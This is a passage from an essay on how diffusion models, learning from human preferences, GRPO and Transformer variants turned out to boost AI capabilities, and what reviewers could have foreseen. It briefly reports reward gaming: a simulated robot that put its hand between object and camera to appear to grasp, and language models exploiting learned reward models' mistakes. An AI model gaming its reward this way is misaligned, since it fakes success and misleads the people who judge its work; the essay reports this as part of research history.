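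For proteins, the noise moves and rotates the molecule's building blocks instead of changing pixels. In 2023 a team led by researchers at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, which turns random arrangements into designs for new proteins. They made one designed to attach to an influenza virus protein, and electron microscopy showed a structure nearly identical to the design.

A robot's next few movements can also be written as a list of numbers. In 2023 a group based at Columbia University trained networks to turn noise into such lists, based on images from the robot's cameras. Their method, Diffusion Policy, improved on earlier ones by an average of 46.9% across about a dozen tasks.

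These applications needed new networks and new ways of representing the data, but the central procedure stayed the same. They all involve continuous quantities, which a program can make slightly noisier in a way it can't with words.

### Text, where diffusion is still behind

Researchers have tried two ways around this. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) dates the first attempts to 2021, when several groups replaced normal noise with random changes to the words. In 2022 others represented each word as a vector and added normal noise to it. A 2023 study found one such model 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive model, which writes one token at a time, as nearly all large language models do. Work on the vector approach then almost stopped, although Dieleman, who helped develop it, sees a revival in 2026.

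The approach that changes the words is close to the 2015 experiment on binary sequences. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula in which each token either stays the same or is replaced with a random token from the vocabulary. With a two-token vocabulary, this is the formula Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used for bits.

Many other models hide tokens instead of replacing them. A 2025 study estimated that these masked models need 16 times the training compute of autoregressive ones. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this. They got a similar figure, 17.8, with the older scoring method, but 12.8 when they scored the same models in the order they fill in tokens. Newer designs that produce text in blocks, and use diffusion only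 inside each block, needed 7.8 times the compute of autoregressive models for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times for blocks of 4.

Part of that improvement comes from giving up what makes diffusion attractive, because a model with blocks of one token would simply be autoregressive. The compute-equivalent gain (see the first section) of diffusion for text is below 1, between about 0.08 and 0.33. Little suggests that scale will fix this. The fitted curves for the best block designs run almost parallel to the autoregressive curve, so the gap would stay about the same. The curve for models without blocks is steeper, and 10,000 times more compute would reduce their gap from 12.8 to about 7. But the fitted budgets differ by a factor of only 17, so extrapolating that far is little more than a guess.

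Diffusion is attractive because trained models can generate output quickly. Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma by retraining an existing autoregressive model, Gemma 4, to refine 256 tokens at a time. DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time, which helps show where the losses come from.

| | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
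| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |

In competition mathematics, most of the loss appears only when the model writes in blocks. One likely reason is that the model generates many tokens at once, picking each without using the others. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both fit, it may write "New Angeles" and have to fix it in a later step. It also writes shorter answers in this mode, which leaves less room for reasoning. In programming, retraining caused more of the loss than writing in blocks did.

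The speeds in the table are for a single user. At around 32 simultaneous requests, ordinary Gemma 4 starts to produce more text in total than the diffusion version, because each loading of its parameters then serves many users. Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from Inception Labs, does better on quality, scoring 91.7 in competition mathematics and 79.4 in programming, slightly above Gemma 4, but only 75.2 in science.

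Diffusion may prove more useful for text as a component. In 2020, Jonathan Ho and colleagues looked forward to using diffusion models "as components in other types of generative models". Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, added a small set of diffusion parameters to an autoregressive model. The diffusion part drafts several tokens at once, and the original model accepts or rejects them in a way that preserves the quality of its text. This made generation up to three times faster, and up to twice as fast when the hardware was handling as many simultaneous requests as it could hold. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every test they ran of tool use, programming and reasoning over long texts.

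### What reviewers in 2015 and 2020 could have concluded

"Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics" (2015) made a very strong claim of generality, and the mechanism and the test on binary data supported it. The method's usefulness became clear only after researchers changed the prediction target, simplified the loss and used networks built from techniques that mostly did not exist in 2015. A reviewer that year could have concluded that the method applied to many kinds of data, but had no good reason to think it would beat the alternatives on any important one. Adversarial networks and several other generative models of the time were just as general in principle, so a reviewer who flagged diffusion for its generality would have had to flag them as well.

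By 2020 the evidence was much stronger. The method matched the best adversarial networks on one standard test, it trained stably, and its loss contained nothing specific to images. "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" proposed trying it on other kinds of data, and the speech models followed within three months. A reviewer could reasonably have flagged it as a likely advance for images, sound and video, and inferred that it might work for other continuous data, such as the shapes of molecules.

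The scale of diffusion's success was harder to foresee. It depended partly on using language models to steer generation, which came later, and on making generation many times faster. "I'm not going to pretend I saw all this coming," Jonathan Ho told Quanta Magazine. This is also a recollection, but it deserves more weight than most because it runs against hindsight bias.

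## Learning from human preferences: safety research that made products better

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed learning from human preferences mainly to make AI systems safer. People compare outputs, and training steers the system towards the kind they prefer. The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and video games. Within about five years, developers were using the same procedure to turn language models into popular assistants. By then, people worried about AI were arguing over whether safety researchers had sped up the commercial race.

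### Choosing between two clips

In reinforcement learning, someone has to write a formula for the reward that the program learns to earn. This is easy for a game with a score but hard for scrambling an egg, and a slightly wrong formula can reward behaviour that nobody wanted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with a second network, the reward model, which learns from people's choices. Three processes run side by side:

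1. The program acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices made so far.

The reward model gives a number to every moment of a clip. If the totals for two clips are R_1 and R_2, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is

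P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R_1) / (exp(R_1) + exp(R_2))

Suppose the goal is a backflip. Clip 1 shows a half-turn and has a total predicted reward of R_1 = 1.5, while clip 2 shows a fall and has a total of R_2 = 0.5. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is e^1.5/(e^1.5 + e^0.5) = 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65) = 0.73. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71. If the person picks clip 1, training raises R_1 relative to R_2. Elo ratings work in much the same way.

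The method needed little human work. People spent between 30 minutes and five hours making 700 comparisons for a robotics task or 5,500 for an Atari game. For one game, the comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25. The simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were uneven. The program beat a standard method at the racing game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert.

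OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that training the backflip, for which no reward formula existed, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Staff then spent two hours writing a formula for the same trick and got a less elegant flip. The announcement also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

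### Motive and forecasts in 2017

Safety was the declared motive. Christiano and colleagues connected the work to concerns that reinforcement learning systems' objectives might not match human values. The DeepMind blog post *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) presented it as the first result of a collaboration on AI safety, and OpenAI ended its announcement by inviting readers to join its safety team.

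The forecasts of wider use were vague. Christiano and colleagues wrote that freeing reinforcement learning from hand-written rewards "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly" and hoped for applications to complex real-world tasks, but they did not mention training a system to write. Leike and colleagues suggested letting people give feedback in ordinary language, but that concerns how people instruct the system, not what it learns to produce.

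A careful reader could also have seen that the method might apply to text. The formula requires only a number for each output, so it could compare two paragraphs instead of two clips. The paper cites a 2012 paper on learning dialogue control from preferences and a 2016 paper on language games.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) received three reviews at NIPS. One reviewer predicted that the paper would get a lot of attention and asked how good the reward model was, since that would matter for "extensions to other domains". Another called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones, and the third found the contribution rather incremental. Christiano and colleagues said that their approach followed work from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was scaling it up. As with the Transformer, judging the paper by the novelty of its components would have been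 misleading.

### From clips to text

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People picked the best of four continuations of a text. A reward model learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

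Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and ρ is its probability under the original model. The second term penalises the model in training for drifting away from ordinary text. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as probable, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3, so a score of 2.0 counts as 1.7.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes using 5,000 human comparisons to train the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred its text to the original model's 88% and 86% of the time, respectively. Summaries took 60,000 comparisons and came out worse. The model mostly copied whole sentences, because the instructions told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The paper still called this line of work important "both from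 a capability and safety perspective", so its relevance to capabilities was on record three years before ChatGPT.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues got much better summaries by using larger models, supervising labelers more closely and collecting about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the advantage came from writing longer summaries. Past a certain point, optimizing harder for the reward model's scores kept raising them, but people liked the summaries less.

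The same paper described its techniques as "generic", suitable for any task in which people can judge the outputs, and named dialogue, translation, question answering, speech and music. Its broader impacts statement said that malicious users could train models to manipulate people, and that the techniques could lead to job losses.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from one task to nearly everything customers asked of GPT-3. A model trained to predict the next word does not necessarily follow instructions. When they asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments.

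Training had three steps and used human data from about 40 contractors. The model first imitated answers the contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model on 31,000 prompts, with the same kind of penalty as in 2019. The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters and called them InstructGPT.

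Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is 135 times as large. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. Labelers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT also followed instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although examples of either were very rare in the human data. By March 2022, then, there was direct evidence that the method was general within language.

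### Usefulness and raw performance

Measured by labelers' preferences, the compute-equivalent gain is above 100, because the larger model was 135 times the size of the smaller one and all GPT-3 models trained on about the same amount of text. On two reading tests and in translation from French, however, the gain is below 1, because InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 even after the team mixed ordinary text into the training to limit the damage. The labelers' preference therefore does not mean that the small model had become as capable as the large one.

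Both figures are correct, because they measure different things. GPT-3 had learned a great deal from its training text but often failed to apply it to the user's request. Preference training made that knowledge much easier to access and probably added little to it. It also took little compute, since the final stage for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself.

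A safety review that measured only raw performance would therefore have missed most of the important effects. Usefulness attracts customers and investment, and it gives people without expertise access to abilities that a model already has. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that making a model better at following instructions also makes it easier to misuse. When they told InstructGPT to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

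### Did it speed up commercial AI?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with a similar method. Two months later Paul Christiano, who had led much of this research before leaving OpenAI in early 2021, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He guessed that his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

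Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The dates and experiments can partly resolve this disagreement.

| Date | Event |
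|---|---|
| June 2017 | Preferences train simulated robots and Atari players |
| September 2019 | OpenAI applies the method to GPT-2 |
| September 2020 | The summarisation paper calls the techniques generic |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT paper |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT |

Christiano thought that training on good written dialogues would have had a very similar effect to training on human preferences, and that ChatGPT owed more to its free, convenient chat interface and to improvements in the underlying models. OpenAI's models did improve in other ways during the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But the InstructGPT experiments suggest that preferences added something substantial. About 73% of the time, labelers chose the full version over a model of the same size that had only been trained to imitate human answers.

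That comparison is not quite fair, because the full version also used more human data. Stiennon and colleagues had the same problem and said they could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. Commenters also compared two OpenAI models from 2022, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without, and Christiano considered the difference modest. But the model trained without reinforcement learning had learned from outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so its training also used human preferences.

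**Would others have done it soon?** Others would clearly have pursued the idea without OpenAI's safety team. Christiano considered it "overdetermined" that someone would do so soon. Ziegler and colleagues list several groups that had already used human judgements to train language systems, including one for translation in 2018 and one for dialogue in 2019. Another group was learning a reward model for summaries at the same time.

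My guess is that without the safety researchers, a polished, general version of RLHF would have reached products a year or two later. Habryka said that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system by the time of ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences, in September 2022. But one of the Sparrow paper's senior authors was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's project on language models, so Sparrow is weak evidence of independent discovery.

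Christiano argues that safety research needed learning from human preferences, because more ambitious safety proposals also train models on expensive human judgements and researchers had to make the simple version work first. In one such proposal, two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. His argument has some support, since OpenAI used the method in 2021 to summarise whole books, and people cannot easily check such summaries.

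The argument is weaker as a justification for doing the research so early. Christiano conceded in the comments that most of the follow-up research had not worked well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only later. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundredth of the size that turned out to be necessary. He wrote that researchers could have waited and worked on other approaches in the meantime.

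Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that the main effect of most research is to make things happen sooner, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, but work that brought safety experiments forward by two years may have brought the commercial products forward by two years as well.

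Christiano's and Habryka's estimates moved closer together as they talked. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Both are guesses about the effect of the whole product, and RLHF accounts for only part of that effect.

### The method in 2026

Later methods have replaced parts of the procedure. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the need for a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. It uses the probability formula from 2017, but replaces each total R with β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), which was the penalty in 2019. Ordinary training then makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In tests on summaries and short dialogues, it matched or outperformed the older method.

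Human judges have also become less central. In December 2022 Anthropic described a method in which a model compares answers using a written list of principles. For mathematics and programming, developers now often use reinforcement learning with answers that a computer can check. Researchers still study reward models, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) is about making them easier to interpret and less biased. Companies reveal little about how they train their newest models, so it is hard to tell how much that training still depends on human preferences.

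### Foreseeability and the case against an exemption

I grade the method's use in language as "inferable" in 2017. The paper's own forecasts were too general to be useful predictions, but the formula applied to any output that people could compare, and others had already tried using preferences in dialogue. Christiano recalls testing the method on a small LSTM language model that year and finding the results too poor to pursue. The size of the benefit was hidden because it depended on large pretrained Transformers, which did not yet exist. By September 2020 the grade is "stated", and a reviewer who read the last page of that month's paper would have had two years' warning before ChatGPT.

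A rule exempting safety research from review would have exempted all of these papers. The researchers' motives seem to have been sincere, but they were a poor guide to the papers' effects, and the papers themselves contained the relevant evidence. A flag would have prompted someone to weigh the safety benefits against the likely effect on products, and in 2020 that person might well have favoured publishing.

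There is also reason to expect more such cases. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers may not adopt a safety technique that makes their models worse at other tasks. The techniques that spread will therefore tend to be those that barely reduce performance or that make products better. These are also the most likely to have capability externalities, meaning general capability gains as a side effect.

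## Group relative policy optimization: from school mathematics to general reasoning models

InstructGPT's final training stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains a second large network alongside the language model. In February 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on solving mathematics problems that introduced an alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute. Eleven months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model trained with GRPO that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics.

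### A small model for mathematics problems

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to build an open model with 7 billion parameters that could solve both school arithmetic (the GSM8K test) and competition problems (the MATH test). They started from a coding model and trained it on 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages. They then trained it to imitate 776,000 worked examples, and finally applied GRPO using about 144,000 questions.

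| Stage | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Code model without mathematical training | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| After 500 billion tokens | 64.2% | 36.2% |
| After worked examples | 82.9% | 46.8% |
| After GRPO | 88.2% | 51.7% |

GRPO made the smallest difference of the three stages on both tests, so a reader could reasonably have thought *DeepSeekMath* was a paper about training data.

### Comparing answers within a group

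In reinforcement learning, a reward means little without something to compare it with. A score of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. PPO compares the reward with a prediction from a value network, which reads the question and the answer so far. This network is usually about as large as the language model, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. Predicting the reward is also difficult, because the reward normally arrives only when the answer is complete.

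GRPO drops the value network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's reward r_i is compared with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here std is the standard deviation and A_i is the advantage. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct answer and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference model.

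If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes. Otherwise, a small group can replace the value network surprisingly well. In an experiment with 500 arithmetic questions, *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that groups of eight answers gave training signals nearly as accurate as those from an ideal baseline.

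### What the 2024 paper said about wider use

Shao and colleagues used only English questions for GRPO, but scores on a Chinese mathematics test also rose, from 84.6% to 88.8%. They also claimed that their method of collecting web pages would work for other subjects, such as coding, and that mathematical pretraining had improved the model's general knowledge and reasoning, but neither claim was about GRPO.

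After reinforcement learning, the model's most frequent answer was correct more often, but its chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts did not improve. Shao and colleagues therefore thought that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, with no "enhancement of fundamental capabilities".

### DeepSeek-R1

For *DeepSeek-R1*, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek first trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had not yet been trained as an assistant. *DeepSeekMath* had used a learned reward model, but R1-Zero's rewards came from fixed rules. A program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran code against test cases, and the model earned a further reward for marking off its reasoning in the required format.

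The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long, a limit later raised to 65,536, compared with 1,024 in 2024. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Answers became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000 in rented computing time, not counting the base model.

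R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages: a few thousand readable examples, a round of GRPO, about 800,000 more examples, and a final round of GRPO that also used learned reward models. The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built on the same base model.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
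| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero shows most clearly what GRPO did without the other training stages. It was much better than V3 at reasoning, but worse at following instructions than even the base model before GRPO, which scored 58.6. DeepSeek's reasoning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, so the science score isn't a clean test of transfer.

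### Algorithm, checkable answers or starting model?

Later versions of the R1 paper compare GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting, which relies partly on the value network's estimates for unfinished answers. When DeepSeek changed the setting so that PPO evaluated each step by the final reward, it came close to GRPO. GRPO therefore seems to have helped mainly by saving memory and tuning effort, rather than by reaching scores that PPO could not.

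Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts mathematics and code, which have verifiable answers, with people's subjective preferences about text. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because a model trained against them for a long time tends to exploit their mistakes. In one run, the score from a learned helpfulness model kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. In R1's final training round, DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

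Shorter training runs don't always need checkable answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes a model trained on chat prompts with a learned reward model and no reference answers. That model scored 79.2 on a set of MATH problems, compared with 79.8 for a model trained on mathematics with checkable answers and 71.6 for the starting model.

The gains from reinforcement learning depended on the starting model. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their answers grew longer and more repetitive without meaningful improvement on AIME. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek later had some success with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version tuned to follow instructions.

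Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when they gave it only the question, but 0.0% when they put the question inside R1's standard prompt. Researchers who start training with that prompt could therefore overestimate how much mathematics the model learns, because the training partly restores an ability it already had.

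None of these experiments varies all three factors together, so they can't show how much each one contributed. But they fit a simple account in which a strong base model sometimes solves a hard problem, a reliable checker identifies the successes, and either GRPO or well-tuned PPO makes them more common.

### Does practice in mathematics improve other abilities?

Some of the evidence for transfer is strong. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on mathematics problems that included almost no programming raised scores on HumanEval, a programming test, by 24.4 points. The improvement in mathematics came from fewer reasoning errors, not better formatting. Training on other tasks can also improve mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of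 hard olympiad problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

Other studies found smaller or one-sided effects. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), training on mathematics left programming and general reasoning scores unchanged or slightly higher. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a small Qwen model with GRPO on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but its performance on logic and on puzzles barely changed when it trained on other subjects. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found that learning to pick the best solution to a mathematics problem also helped with code, but learning to do so for code helped only weakly with mathematics. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a result in which training on code alone lowered mathematics scores by 3.31%.

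So many kinds of training may improve models' performance in mathematics because their pretraining data already contains a great deal of it. Scores on math tests can also rise just because a model presents its answers differently. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), accuracy on MATH problems rose from 13% to 55% after imitation training, largely because the original model had not put its answers in the expected format. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 65%.

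The clearest evidence that the starting model matters comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't bring a general improvement.

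Cheng and colleagues also compared the Qwen model's solutions before and after training, using 16 per question at each stage. The average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that training mostly concentrated the model on strategies it already had. However, 12.7% of the later solutions used a strategy missing from the earlier 16. Some of these strategies may have been new, but others may have been too rare to appear in so small a sample.

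The share of problems solved within many attempts, which had not improved in 2024, fell on some tasks and rose on others. In mathematics, the trained models usually solved fewer problems than the original models when both had 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Shao and colleagues' cautious conclusion therefore fit many cases but did not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

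The working definition of a general capability multiplier concerns the technique, so GRPO can meet it even though a model trained on mathematics does not reliably become better at everything. Developers can apply GRPO separately to each new task. *Beyond Localization* (2026) uses it for spatial reasoning about panoramic images, and *BiasGRPO* (2026) uses it to reduce social bias in text, where no program can check the answer. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher Huan Sun calls R1 "quite influential" among researchers.

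### Corrections to the formula

Two of GRPO's divisions have side effects. One divides each answer's contribution to the training objective by the answer's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 100. This encourages long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues argue that it may explain part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, which many people had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. They found the same division by length in popular PPO programs written before GRPO.

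Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. If one answer in 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.50 if half are correct, so the division scales up the harder question about twice as much. Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the division by response length, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 43.3% on AIME 2024 in 27 hours on eight GPUs.

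Another related method, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers. The table shows the advantages for the earlier example, in which one of four answers is correct.

| Method | Correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.00 | −0.33 |

The ratio is three to one in every row, so the methods differ only in how much weight they give the whole question. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this holds generally. It also covers DAPO, which skips questions whose answers all receive the same reward.

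The original GRPO is still in use, including in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, while *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds on Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists many more variants and finds that each changes only one or two parts of the original. One uses the median instead of the mean for groups of two to four answers, and another shortens answers by 35–61% without losing accuracy. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026) describes the variants as "largely heuristic", meaning they work in practice but have little theory behind them. Companies rarely disclose which version they use for their commercial models.

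### What to flag in early 2024

A reviewer in February 2024 had good reason to expect GRPO to work outside mathematics. The formula needs only several answers to the same prompt and a score for each. Developers were already using PPO to train assistants on human preferences, so a replacement that needed fewer computing resources would be useful to them too. Shao and colleagues also remarked that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which are usually trained on comparisons.

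The same reviewer had little reason to expect R1. GRPO had added 4.9 points on MATH, apparently by making the model more often give correct answers it could already produce, and the 1,024-token limit gave a model little space to notice and fix its mistakes. Allowing longer answers might not have revealed much either, given DeepSeek's failures with small models.

Restricting GRPO alone would probably have achieved little. PPO was already public, and researchers at Cohere published a study of RLOO for language models in the same month as *DeepSeekMath*. OpenAI also used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1, released in September 2024, but has not disclosed which algorithm it used.

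The training recipe was more worth flagging than GRPO. It combined a strong base model, hard questions with checkable answers, long responses and a large amount of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's own summary of what made R1 possible listed hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, but not GRPO. Some of this was visible earlier. AlphaGo Zero had shown in 2017 how far a program could get by learning from wins and losses, and *DeepSeekMath* contained thousands of questions with known answers. A reviewer could have asked what would happen if someone combined the two ideas at a much larger scale, although the paper did not have the evidence to answer that.

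Flagging the recipe would also have drawn attention to how easily its results spread to other models. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate R1's answers, and that model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored only 47.0%.

GRPO's wide use in training language models was inferable in February 2024, although its inventors did not predict it. The size of the gain from the whole recipe was hidden until developers combined it with stronger base models and much longer answers. The recipe's grade later becomes "stated" because the published R1 paper predicts success on "any task that can be effectively evaluated by a verifier".

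## Most proposed improvements do not transfer

The six techniques covered so far all spread widely, so we cannot use them to estimate how often promising proposals do. Several research groups have provided some of the missing evidence by rebuilding many published techniques and testing them under equal conditions. In these tests, most of the claimed improvements shrank or disappeared.

### Fifty-one variants of the Transformer

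By 2020, researchers had proposed many changes to the Transformer, but the most widely used language models had adopted few of them. To find out why, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) rebuilt more than 40 of these changes in the code behind T5, a Google language model. Counting different settings and combinations, it tested 51 variants against a baseline with 223 million parameters. Nearly all the variants roughly matched the baseline in parameter count or number of operations, and the study did not tune the training settings for each one.

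The researchers first trained every variant to fill in gaps in about 34 billion tokens of web text, then trained it further on three tasks: a group of language-understanding tests, summarising news articles and answering questions from memory. They separately trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German.

Fifteen of the 51 variants ended the first stage with a lower loss than the baseline. Four of those were lower by 0.01 or less, which could be due to chance variation between runs. Only six variants beat the baseline on the loss and on all four tasks. The table shows those six and the Universal Transformer, a more ambitious redesign.

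| Variant | Loss | Understanding | Summaries | Questions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.66 | 17.78 | 23.02 | 26.62 |
| GeGLU | 1.792 | 75.96 | 18.27 | 24.87 | 26.87 |
| ReGLU | 1.803 | 76.17 | 18.36 | 24.87 | 27.02 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 | 18.20 | 24.34 | 27.02 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.45 | 17.94 | 24.07 | 27.14 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 74.55 | 18.13 | 24.08 | 26.94 |
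| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 75.38 | 18.02 | 26.19 | 26.81 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.13 | 14.09 | 19.05 | 23.91 |

These six variants contain only three ideas. GeGLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU are gated units, in which the small network after each attention step computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them together. Mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer both use only some of their parameters for each token. The third idea is RMSNorm.

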